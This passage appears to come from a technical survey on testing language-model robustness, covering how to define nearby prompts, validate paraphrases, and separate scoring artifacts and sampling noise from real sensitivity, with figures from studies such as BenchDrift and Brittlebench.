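Rules cover only the changes that somebody thought of. Cho and colleagues' catalogue has 32 rules for sentiment analysis, but 20 of them come from a single paper. XSTest consists entirely of single-sentence questions in English. Failing such a test reveals a weakness, but Gardner and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues both warn that passing does not establish the corresponding strength. An edit-distance certificate, by contrast, covers every text that a narrow set of changes can produce.

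Rules reduce the work of labelling, but someone still has to decide whether each rule fits the text. Unless a formula supplies the answer, someone also has to check that the rule did what it was supposed to do. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses rules to negate existing test questions. Its validation combined automatic checks, language models and people.

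Combining rules creates further problems. Replacing "good" with "bad" should make the answer negative, and so should adding "not". Doing both gives "The film was not bad", which is positive or perhaps neutral. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska leave out one such combination, nested negation, because it makes negation considerably harder to recognise. Their rule therefore does not allow changing "the movie was good" into "it is false that the movie wasn't good".

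Rules that never changed the correct answer would need no radius, because any chain of them would also preserve it. But if each change has an independent 5% chance of altering the correct answer, only about 60% of texts still have their original answer after ten changes. Checking every combination by hand is unrealistic, because the 32 sentiment rules can be applied in 992 ordered pairs and 29,760 ordered triples, not counting the choice of texts.

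## Why are the neighbours of a prompt hard to define?

A film review is one text with one label, so a tester only has to work out which changes preserve that label. A chatbot's prompt usually combines several texts by different writers, and the changes that preserve the correct reply differ from one text to another. Suppose a rail company's chatbot receives the prompt below. The correct reply is that the passenger cannot have a refund.

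| Part of the prompt | Content | Harmless change | Change that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | "You must quote the rule that applies." | "the relevant rule" | "may" instead of "must" |
| Examples | three past questions with good replies | put them in another order | add a reply that ignores the rules |
| Retrieved documents | five passages of company policy, including "We refund Advance tickets cancelled at least 14 days before travel." | put them in another order | "10 days" instead of "14 days" |
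| Earlier turns | the passenger said she has an Advance ticket | leave out her greeting | "Flexible" instead of "Advance" |
| User's request | "I cancelled 12 days before travel. Can I get a refund?" | "Can I get my money back?" | "15 days" instead of "12 days" |

Changing "14" to "10" edits one character and changes the correct reply from no to yes. Reordering the passages can take thousands of edits but should not change the correct reply. Replacing "must" with "may" does not change the refund decision, but it allows the reply to omit the rule. Such words also strongly affect models' judgements. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models overwhelmingly classified sentences containing "must" or "have to" as obligations, even in a dataset of commonsense judgements where nothing was necessarily obligatory.

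### Reordering and replacing documents

Reordering passages is harmless on average, at least for simple factual questions. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave four open models the five passages that a search program ranked highest for each question, and tried five orderings, one of them random. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no ordering produced a statistically significant difference from random shuffling for any model.

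But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if a new order makes ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that answers to individual questions varied substantially between orders of the same five documents, even when the document containing the answer always came first. The prompts were under 1,000 tokens, so length was not the cause.

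Order can also carry information. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the prompt includes a statement that the documents are ranked. Shuffling the documents makes that statement false, so a tester would also have to remove it.

Replacing a document is riskier than moving one, even if neither the old nor the new document contains the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by how often a model tries to answer from it instead of saying that it has no answer. Adding one highly distracting passage to a prompt that already had the right passage lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by about six percentage points. The correct answer had not changed, so the extra errors were real failures. A tester who treats all irrelevant passages as interchangeable would miss them.

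### One digit in a long prompt

A limit on the share of text that may change works poorly for long prompts. If the rail prompt has 20,000 tokens, changing "14" to "10" alters about 0.005% of them. A limit of 1% would allow 200 changed tokens, enough to replace the passenger's whole request. The effect of a change also depends on its location. The same edit in a passage about luggage allowances would not matter. If a second passage repeated the 14-day rule, changing only one passage would create a contradiction with no clear correct answer.

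Setting a separate limit for each part of the prompt doesn't solve the problem unless the limit for retrieved documents treats numbers differently from other words. The documents contain the decisive digit, but they also tolerate the most rearrangement, so a limit loose enough to allow that rearrangement would also allow the digit to change.

### When a different answer is right

A sentiment classifier chooses from a few labels, but the passenger's question has thousands of good replies. The tester therefore has to decide which features of the reply should stay the same, which here could be the refund decision and the rule quoted, but not the wording. For a request such as "write a poem about trains", two very different poems may both be fine, and a tester can only check constraints such as length and subject.

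Some rewordings also give the model information about the user. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) treats legal, academic and casual versions of an instruction as semantically equivalent. That is reasonable for an arithmetic question. But if the passenger asks for her refund in legal language, a reply that explains how to make a formal complaint may be better than a friendly one-line answer, although both should still refuse the refund.

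In medicine, a small change to a prompt may reasonably change even the decision. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that small changes to a patient's message can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, and that no rewording is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. In one of their examples, a paraphrase changes a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache", which some doctors might read as worse. They also note that a model is sometimes right to take a patient's gender into account, so a changed answer after a gender swap isn't always a fault.

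### Paraphrases written and checked by models

Checking thousands of rewordings by hand is expensive, so researchers often have one language model write them and another check them. Suppose the first model rewords "at least 14 days before travel" as "up to 14 days before travel", and the second accepts it. The test then passes a chatbot that misreads the new rule in the same way and leaves its reply unchanged, and fails one that reads the rule correctly and offers a refund.

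The instructions in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tell people checking paraphrases to reject any that flip a negation, change a number or name, reverse a comparison, swap the subject and object, or change the modality (such as by replacing "must" with "may").

The share of paraphrases that pass such checks varies. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 paraphrases of 100 questions. They accepted 83%, counting one paraphrase per question. If one paraphrase in six changes the question, a model that answers every version correctly can still look inconsistent.

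*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports better results from a pipeline that filters paraphrases automatically. Human judgements agreed with the pipeline on more than 92% of pairs in each of four datasets. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports agreement of 96.9% to 98.0% for three of the same datasets. Both papers give the same number of pairs for each of those three, so they may be reporting the same annotations. The datasets contain short factual questions and maths problems, which are much easier to compare than prompts with instructions, documents and earlier turns.

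*Same Question, Different Answers* also tried a stricter filter that kept a paraphrase only if several models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, accepted it. This removes errors that only one model misses, but not those that all of them miss.

For instructions, it helps to ask whether two prompts require the same task instead of whether they are similar. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked three annotators this question, and they agreed well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Annotators for the rail prompt would need to know that the task is to apply the refund rule.

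### Answers vary even when the prompt does not

A language model usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a tester runs the original prompt once and the changed prompt once, the replies may differ because of this randomness rather than the change.

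When each answer is a number, a tester can measure the two kinds of variation separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this with two standard deviations:

- σ_seed is the spread of the answers when the same prompt runs ten times;
- σ_prompt is the spread across 30 wordings of the prompt, with the temperature at zero to keep random variation low.

A test that runs each wording only once cannot separate random variation from the effect of the wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) has this limitation, so it describes its estimate of that effect as an upper bound.

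How far apart two prompts seem also depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the output was, but only 4% of the variation in how much the models produced. Differences between repeated runs of the same model explained 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in quantity.

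A tester needs a distance between outputs as well as between inputs. For questions with a few possible answers, the simplest is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. It misses smaller shifts. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, the most likely answer is still "yes". The Jensen–Shannon divergence registers this shift because it measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found it much better than the flip rate at detecting small effects. But it needs the model's probabilities, which some companies do not reveal, and the probability of the next token is little help in comparing replies several paragraphs long.

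### Comparing distributions of replies

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method for free-text replies that needs only the replies themselves. They call it distribution-based perturbation analysis. It tests the hypothesis that a change to the prompt has no effect on the distribution of replies:

1. Run the original prompt *k* times and the changed prompt *k* times.
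2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of replies to the original prompt. This gives a list *P*₀, which shows how much replies vary when nothing changes. Then compare every reply to the original with every reply to the changed prompt, which gives a second list, *P*₁.
3. Measure the distance between the two lists. This is the effect size, ω.
4. Mix all 2*k* replies together, divide them at random into two groups of *k*, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of random divisions that give a distance at least as large as ω.

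Rauba and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the replies' embeddings in step 2 and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence in step 3. Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality, but their method does not need a metric.

Suppose a tester changes "Can I get a refund?" to "Can I get my money back?" and runs each version four times. The original gets three "no" replies and one "yes", while the reworded version gets two of each. For simplicity, two replies have similarity 1 if they give the same decision and 0 otherwise.

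| Comparison | Pairs | Pairs that agree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with original (*P*₀) | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Original with reworded (*P*₁) | 16 | 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 | 50% |

The replies to different prompts disagree no more often than repeated replies to the same prompt. The effect size is 0 and the p-value is 1. But in 6 of the 16 pairs, the original gets "no" and the reworded version gets "yes", so a tester who ran each version once could easily have blamed the rewording for the difference. The chatbot is still unreliable, because it gives the wrong decision in three of the eight runs.

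If all four replies to the original prompt were "no" and all four replies to the reworded version were "yes", ω would be 1, its maximum. Only 2 of the 70 ways of dividing the eight replies into two groups of four give a distance that large, so the p-value would be about 0.03. With so few runs, the test can detect only very large effects, and a high p-value does not show that a change is harmless.

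The method can also miss a large effect because it never compares the replies to the changed prompt with one another. Suppose the original prompt gets "yes" half the time and the changed prompt always gets "no". Two replies to the original prompt agree about half the time, and a reply to the original agrees with a reply to the changed prompt about as often. Running the prompts more times doesn't reveal the difference, because both rates stay near half.

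### What the test found

Rauba and colleagues added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" to a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles not to change the replies and four other roles (comedian, robot from the future, reviewer for an AI conference, child) to change them. The table shows how many roles in each group had a statistically significant effect, for six of the nine models.

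| Model | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

They conclude that the larger models respond to roles as expected and the smaller ones do not. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since it did as well as GPT-3.5. It's also debatable whether a nurse and a medical supervisor should give identical advice.

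Whether the test finds a significant effect depends heavily on the choice of distance. In a comparison of four embedding models, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the model used in most of the experiments, but all of them did with each of the other three models. The distance used in step 3 also mattered. None of the medical roles had a significant effect under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but all four did under three versions of energy distance. The order of the effect sizes varied less. "Child" and "comedian" had larger effects than any medical role with all four embedding models, although "comedian" was only slightly ahead with the model used in most of the experiments. A tester should therefore choose the distances before looking at the results, and report the effect size as well as the p-value.

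Prompt length matters too. In prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a detectable effect. The role may have influenced the models less at these lengths, or the test may have become less able to detect its effect.

Rauba and colleagues also used the method to look for excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. They asked models for advice on a patient's risk of heart disease, then changed details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as the cholesterol level. A good model's replies shift only when the relevant details change. Phi-3 did best when the tester accepted a 1% rate of false alarms, and Mistral 7B did best at 5%. The test detects only that the advice changed, so the new advice could still be wrong.

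### More than noise, but no more than a paraphrase

A change to a prompt can affect a model's answers more than random variation does, but no more than an ordinary rewording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

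They then made four kinds of change to 100 patients' messages: swapping gender words, removing them, adding expressions of uncertainty and adding colourful language. With three questions per message and two Llama models, this gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the answers varied more than they did across repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop from 14 to 2 may be due to the second comparison using a stricter test.

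For this comparison to be fair, the paraphrases have to change a similar amount of text, because larger rewordings changed more answers. They also have to preserve meaning, because paraphrases that don't could raise the baseline enough to hide a real effect of gender. The comparison therefore uses a set of harmless changes instead of a fixed radius, but the tester still has to justify that set.

### A ball of prompts

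*Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual definition of a neighbourhood to prompts. The neighbourhood of a prompt *p*, written *B*(*p*, ρ), contains every prompt *p*′ within distance ρ of *p*.

Their method, TARE, looks for a prompt whose worst neighbour still does well. It aims to minimise the largest loss in *B*(*p*, ρ), rather than just *L*(*p*), the loss for prompt *p*, which measures how badly the model performs with that prompt. The definition leaves the distance open. Wan and colleagues say it could reflect edit distance, embedding distance or membership of a family of transformations, and these choices give very different neighbourhoods.

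A second version, ATARE, allows more change in some parts of the prompt than in others. It measures the change in each part, Δ(*p*, *p*′), and multiplies it by a weight, so that the neighbourhood contains every *p*′ with

‖*W*Δ(*p*, *p*′)‖ ≤ ρ.

Suppose the rule about the output format has a weight of 0.8, the opening "You are a helpful assistant" has a weight of 0.2, and ρ is 0.4. If only one part changes, the format rule can move by 0.5 and the opening by 2. A part gets a high weight if changing it has caused a large increase in the model's loss.

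This makes sense for improving a prompt, but it would be a poor basis for a robustness test because, like the Fisher metric, it shrinks the neighbourhood where the model is most fragile. If a chatbot fails whenever someone rewords the format rule, that rule would get a high weight, and the test would allow hardly any rewording of it.

In practice, Wan and colleagues do not calculate either distance. For TARE, they ask GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write three slightly different versions of the prompt that keep its intent but might perform worse. They run all three on a batch of three training questions and treat the version that performs worst as the worst neighbour. They then ask the language model for an improved prompt. For ATARE, they first have a language model sort the prompt into constraints, methods and style. They then ask for minimal changes to the constraints, moderate changes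 to the methods and creative changes to the style. The paper's instructions contain no radius or numerical weights, so the size of the neighbourhood depends on how much the language model changes the prompt when it follows them.

Wan and colleagues found that the resulting prompts worked better on average than those from TextGrad, which improves a prompt using a language model's written feedback but does not test its neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote the changes, the average gain over 20 combinations of task and model was 2.3 percentage points for TARE and 3.6 for ATARE. ATARE's gains ranged from zero to 12.2 points, with the largest on a task that involves tracking swapped objects. Three of the four tasks had only 100 test questions each, so many of the smaller gains amount to two or three questions.

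These figures show that looking at a few variants helps to find a better prompt. They cover only the finished prompts as written, so they do not measure how well those prompts would work if reworded.

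## How much do answers change when a prompt is reworded or reformatted?

Measured effects range from no detectable change to a swing of 76 percentage points in accuracy. The studies differ in which parts of the prompt they changed, how they scored the answers and how they summarised the results.

### Changing only the format

The 76-point swing comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which uses a grammar to generate many layouts for the same prompt. For a prompt of the form "Passage: … || Answer: …", the grammar can change the labels' capitalization, the punctuation after them and the divider between the two fields, but not the words. The paper treats these layouts as equivalent, so nobody has to check whether the meaning has changed.

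Each prompt contained a few worked examples in the chosen layout, followed by a question. For each of 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues sampled ten layouts and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, so the 76-point spread for LLaMA-2-13B is an extreme case. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, switching to another layout gave the other model a lead of at least two points 14% of the time.

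Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, used a much smaller neighbourhood, changing only the character that separates the worked examples. They tried 30 characters, such as commas and hash signs. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it was 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

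GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 69.3% across the characters used to separate examples, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Telling the model which character separates the examples partly fixes the problem, and raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

### Changing the wording

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) sorts rewordings by the linguistic change they make, such as replacing words or altering sentence structure. It covers 26 types of change, 120 tasks and five chat models, giving 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example. The dissertation that includes this study, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025), reports average gains from reworded instructions of 6.4% in writing titles, 6.0% in completing texts and 6.3% in summarising.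 These figures do not measure how much a careless rewording can lower performance.

The neighbourhood of paraphrases is far wider than a set of layouts. Wahle counts "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as paraphrases, although they have no words in common. This width makes it harder to keep the task the same. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, lists "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" as paraphrases of one question. "Yes" is a reasonable answer to the first, but someone asking the second probably wants a short essay.

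### How scoring can create apparent sensitivity

Under log-likelihood scoring, the model doesn't write an answer. The scorer calculates how probable the model finds each listed option and picks the highest. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in to make sugar, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Listed as an option? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ | no | 0.6 |
| oxygen | yes | 0.2 |
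| carbon dioxide | yes | 0.1 |

The model would most likely write "CO₂", but the scorer considers only the listed options, so it records "oxygen" and marks the model wrong. If a reworded prompt asks for the gas's full name, most of the 0.6 may move to "carbon dioxide". The scorer then marks the model right, although the model's most likely answer was carbon dioxide under both prompts.

Exact matching lets the model write a reply, but accepts only certain strings. A scorer that checks whether the reply starts with "B" rejects "The answer is B", so a prompt that encourages full sentences seems to lower accuracy. Sclar and colleagues mostly used a form of log-likelihood scoring, and found even larger spreads with exact matching.

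Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how much the wording of answer options matters. They trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, in the original and in translation, so that both should know the same facts. Under log-likelihood scoring, the smallest English model scored 71.6% on easy school science questions and its Spanish counterpart scored 66.3%. When the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

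Their method, ParaEval, adds about five paraphrases of each option and scores the option by its most probable wording. In the example above, "carbon dioxide" would score 0.6 because "CO₂" is one of its paraphrases. With ParaEval, the gap between the matched models fell below one point on every benchmark.

The wrong options need paraphrases as well as the correct one, because paraphrasing only the correct option raised accuracy on science questions by about 8 to 14 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12 or 13. Part of each change is automatic, since an option with six wordings has six chances to get a high probability. ParaEval doesn't test robustness, because it ignores the wordings on which the model does badly.

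### A flaw in the models or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The templates vary the instructions and the answer format (letters or numbers, for example) but not the question.

With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, ran from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so they probably meant 1.7.)

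On maths problems, where the rule-based scorer recognises equivalent expressions, measured sensitivity was also about as low with that scorer as with the judge. People who marked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge. The case is strong that, for these models and templates, most of the variation in average accuracy came from the scoring.

Rankings and individual answers were less stable. The first two columns of figures below show how consistently the same four open models ranked across templates, where 1 means that their order was the same under every template. People marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and the last column shows the share of those questions that it got right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

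| Benchmark | Ranking consistency, log-likelihood | Ranking consistency, judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On average across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence that templates matter little, and it may be for average accuracy. But on the other 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even though people marked the answers.

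### Rewording the question itself

A later study, *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), avoided rigid scoring and still found large effects. It introduced BenchDrift, which rewrites the benchmark problems instead of the instructions around them. BenchDrift can rephrase a problem, substitute names, add a persona or reorganise the text. One language model writes the versions, a second discards those whose correct answer has changed, and a third judges the replies, accepting "twelve" or "a dozen" for 12. The study tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using about 20 rewordings per problem on average.

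Worst-case accuracy counts a problem as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. Best-case accuracy counts it as correct if the model answers at least one version correctly. Reported accuracy uses only the original wording.

| Model | Benchmark | Worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K, school maths | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-Hard | 16.2% | 61.8% | 93.6% |
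| Phi-4 | GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Mistral 7B | MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

In BenchDrift, the gap between worst and best results averaged 74.7 points over all the models and three benchmarks. This measures something different from Sclar and colleagues' 76-point spread, which compares two layouts, each used for every question in a task. BenchDrift picks the worst wording separately for each problem, which can only make the gap larger.

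A few faulty rewordings would also greatly lower worst-case accuracy. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the correct answer, even a perfect model would have a worst-case accuracy of about 36%, because the other problems would each have at least one faulty version. The same arithmetic applies if the rewordings are sound but the model makes occasional mistakes. Best-case accuracy is inflated by chance in a similar way. On four-option questions, random guessing would be right at least once in 21 tries 99.8% of the time.

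Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked BenchDrift's rewordings by hand. In one of their examples, the program turns a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it doesn't have enough information. The printed part of the rewording contains no measurements, so if the rest contains none either, Phi-4 was right. Using different models to write, check and judge also reduced the average share of problems where a correct answer was lost from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

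Still, the results for single transformations suggest that average accuracy falls too. Rewriting problems in the style of a computer program made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers correct. If those rates applied to a model with 90% accuracy, its accuracy would drop to about 55%. Faulty rewordings may explain some of that drop, but rigid scoring can't. Hua and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for changes to the instructions and answer format, but not for every rewording of a question.

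Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain, while results for weak ones are more mixed. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that starts at 95% accuracy can gain at most five points but can lose up to 95.

### Judges are sensitive too

If a language model scores the answers, its verdicts may depend on the wording of the judging prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five models as judges, each with an original prompt and four rewordings. For example, one version asks whether a reply is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The table gives the agreement between verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

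| Who judged, and what changed | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Models, same prompt run five times | 0.89 |
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Models, reworded: does the evidence support the answer? | 0.69 |
| Models, reworded: does the answer match a reference answer? | 0.47 |
| Models, reworded: how good is an open-ended reply? | 0.28 |

These tests used a temperature near zero. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between runs of the same prompt was only 0.39, so random sampling can cause about as much disagreement as rewording. The similarity of two prompts' embeddings did not predict whether their verdicts agreed (correlation −0.11), which is further evidence against using embedding distance to choose the neighbourhood.

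Hua and colleagues' judge had a fairly easy task, because it compared answers with a known correct one and its own prompt stayed the same across the 12 templates. Replacing the judge changed average accuracy very little, but the judge could still add variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

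### Four ways to summarise a neighbourhood

A tester who has run every wording still has to choose which summary to report, and this can decide which model looks more robust. Suppose two models each answer ten questions under four wordings and make these mistakes:

| Wording | Questions model A gets wrong | Questions model B gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 8, 9, 10 |
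| 4 | 4 | 8, 9, 10 |

Model A scores 90% with every wording, while model B scores 90%, 90%, 70% and 70%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90% | 80% | A |
| Spread between best and worst wording | 0 points | 20 points | A |
| Worst case: questions right under every wording | 60% | 70% | B |
| Flips: questions that are right under some wordings and wrong under others | 40% | 20% | B |

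The mean suits cases where the tested wordings resemble what users type. The spread shows how much a published score could have differed if the researchers had chosen another wording. The worst case suits a threat model in which an attacker can choose the wording for each question. The share of answers that flip between wordings measures consistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong, so a tester should report accuracy too.

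The measured change also depends on how many wordings are tested. Adding wordings can only lower the worst case and raise the spread and the share of flips, while the mean can rise or fall. In BenchDrift, one random rewording per problem revealed 30% of the problems that flipped under the full set, while ten revealed 93%. Worst cases from studies that use different numbers of wordings are therefore not directly comparable.

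*Brittlebench* uses another summary, the share of the variance in correctness that occurs between versions of the same question. A question that the model answers correctly in a fraction *p* of its versions contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to this variance. For model A, four questions have *p* = 0.75 and the rest have *p* = 1, so the average contribution is 0.075. Model A's overall accuracy is 0.9, so the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the share is 83%. Model B's share is 0.05/0.16, or 31%. The paper reports shares of about half for most of the open models and over 25% for the commercial ones. A high share can mean that many answers flip, or that there are few questions the model always gets wrong.

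### What the choice of neighbourhood explains

*Brittlebench* isolates the effect of the neighbourhood by changing the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways while keeping the models, questions and scoring the same. The models write the letter of their answer, so log-likelihood scoring does not affect the results. For each kind of change, the table shows how many points accuracy fell under the most damaging version, averaged over the benchmarks.

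| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears robust when tested only with paraphrases, but fragile when tested only by adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Most models were robust to paraphrases, but GPT-5 was not. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because a category with more versions is more likely to include a damaging one. The paraphrases may also have made some questions easier, because GPT-4o wrote them in standardised wording.

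Combining changes usually did more damage, with accuracy falling by up to about 45% for one small model on MMLU. The order of two changes also mattered. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average drop under typos and similar changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Researchers also shape the neighbourhood by how strictly they screen paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions about protection, used one paraphrase for each of 285 prompts and dropped any that either of two judging models rejected. It found no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the protected subject first across the remaining 262. This neighbourhood is much narrower than BenchDrift's, which has 20 rewordings per problem. The result is also an average, so individual decisions may still have flipped.

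Hua and colleagues kept the questions unchanged while Thakur and colleagues rewrote them, so the difference in neighbourhood explains much of their disagreement. They also summarised their results differently, which widens the gap. The neighbourhood does not explain why Gemma 2's standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5, because the templates were the same and only the scoring changed. The large swings in Sclar and colleagues' study may therefore also partly reflect its scoring, but measuring how much would require marking those models' written answers.

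### Current frontier models

Few of these measurements cover the strongest current models. For questions with a correct answer, the newest proprietary models tested above are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* included GPT-5.1, but reported only how well its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's, not how much they changed when the prompt was reworded.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to describe an alien creature. A panel of three language models then counted how many of ten features, such as the creature's way of moving, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. The paper reports that scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so it averages them over six prompts. Most of the six change the task, for example by giving the planet no light. The prompt closest to a rewording keeps the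 baseline task but asks for full detail, including the creature's biology. With that prompt, the average score rose from 4.26 to 4.84 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 3.07 to 3.36 for GPT-6 Astra.

Random variation could explain both of these rises, because each average covers only 30 descriptions and has a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.3 points. It is unlikely to explain the rise from 4.56 to 6.79 for Grok 4.7, another proprietary model in the study. But some of that rise may be due to longer descriptions, because a feature the description leaves out scores zero, so a request for more detail can raise the score. The task also has no correct answer, so a changed score isn't necessarily a fault.

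## What counts as nearby when text is combined with images or sound?

A prompt can include a photo or a recording as well as text. Image researchers have used pixel distance to define neighbourhoods, but it is reliable only for very small changes. A tester who changes both the text and the image also has to decide how large a change to the image is equivalent to changing a word.

### Where pixel distance fails

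If a perturbation η changes *n* pixel values by η₁, …, ηₙ, its two usual sizes are

‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + … + ηₙ²) and ‖η‖∞ = the largest |ηᵢ|.

Changing two pixels by 0.3 and −0.4 gives an ℓ₂ norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4.

Our example is a scan of a price tag that reads £14.50 in black on white. The scan is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the last row, we assume that the left and right edges of the characters total 1,000 pixels.

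| Change to the scan | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ | Same price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the white background by 0.01 | about 10 | 0.01 | yes |
| Erase the decimal point, a 4-by-4 block | 4 | 1 | no |
| Shift the whole scan sideways by one pixel | about 32 | 1 | yes |

The erasure is the only change that alters the price, but it is the smallest of the three in the ℓ₂ norm. The ℓ∞ norm gives the background change a sensible distance but puts the erasure and the shift at the same distance, the largest possible. No radius in either norm includes both harmless changes and excludes the harmful one.

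Researchers have known about both failures for years. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), for example, points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see while barely changing the norm.

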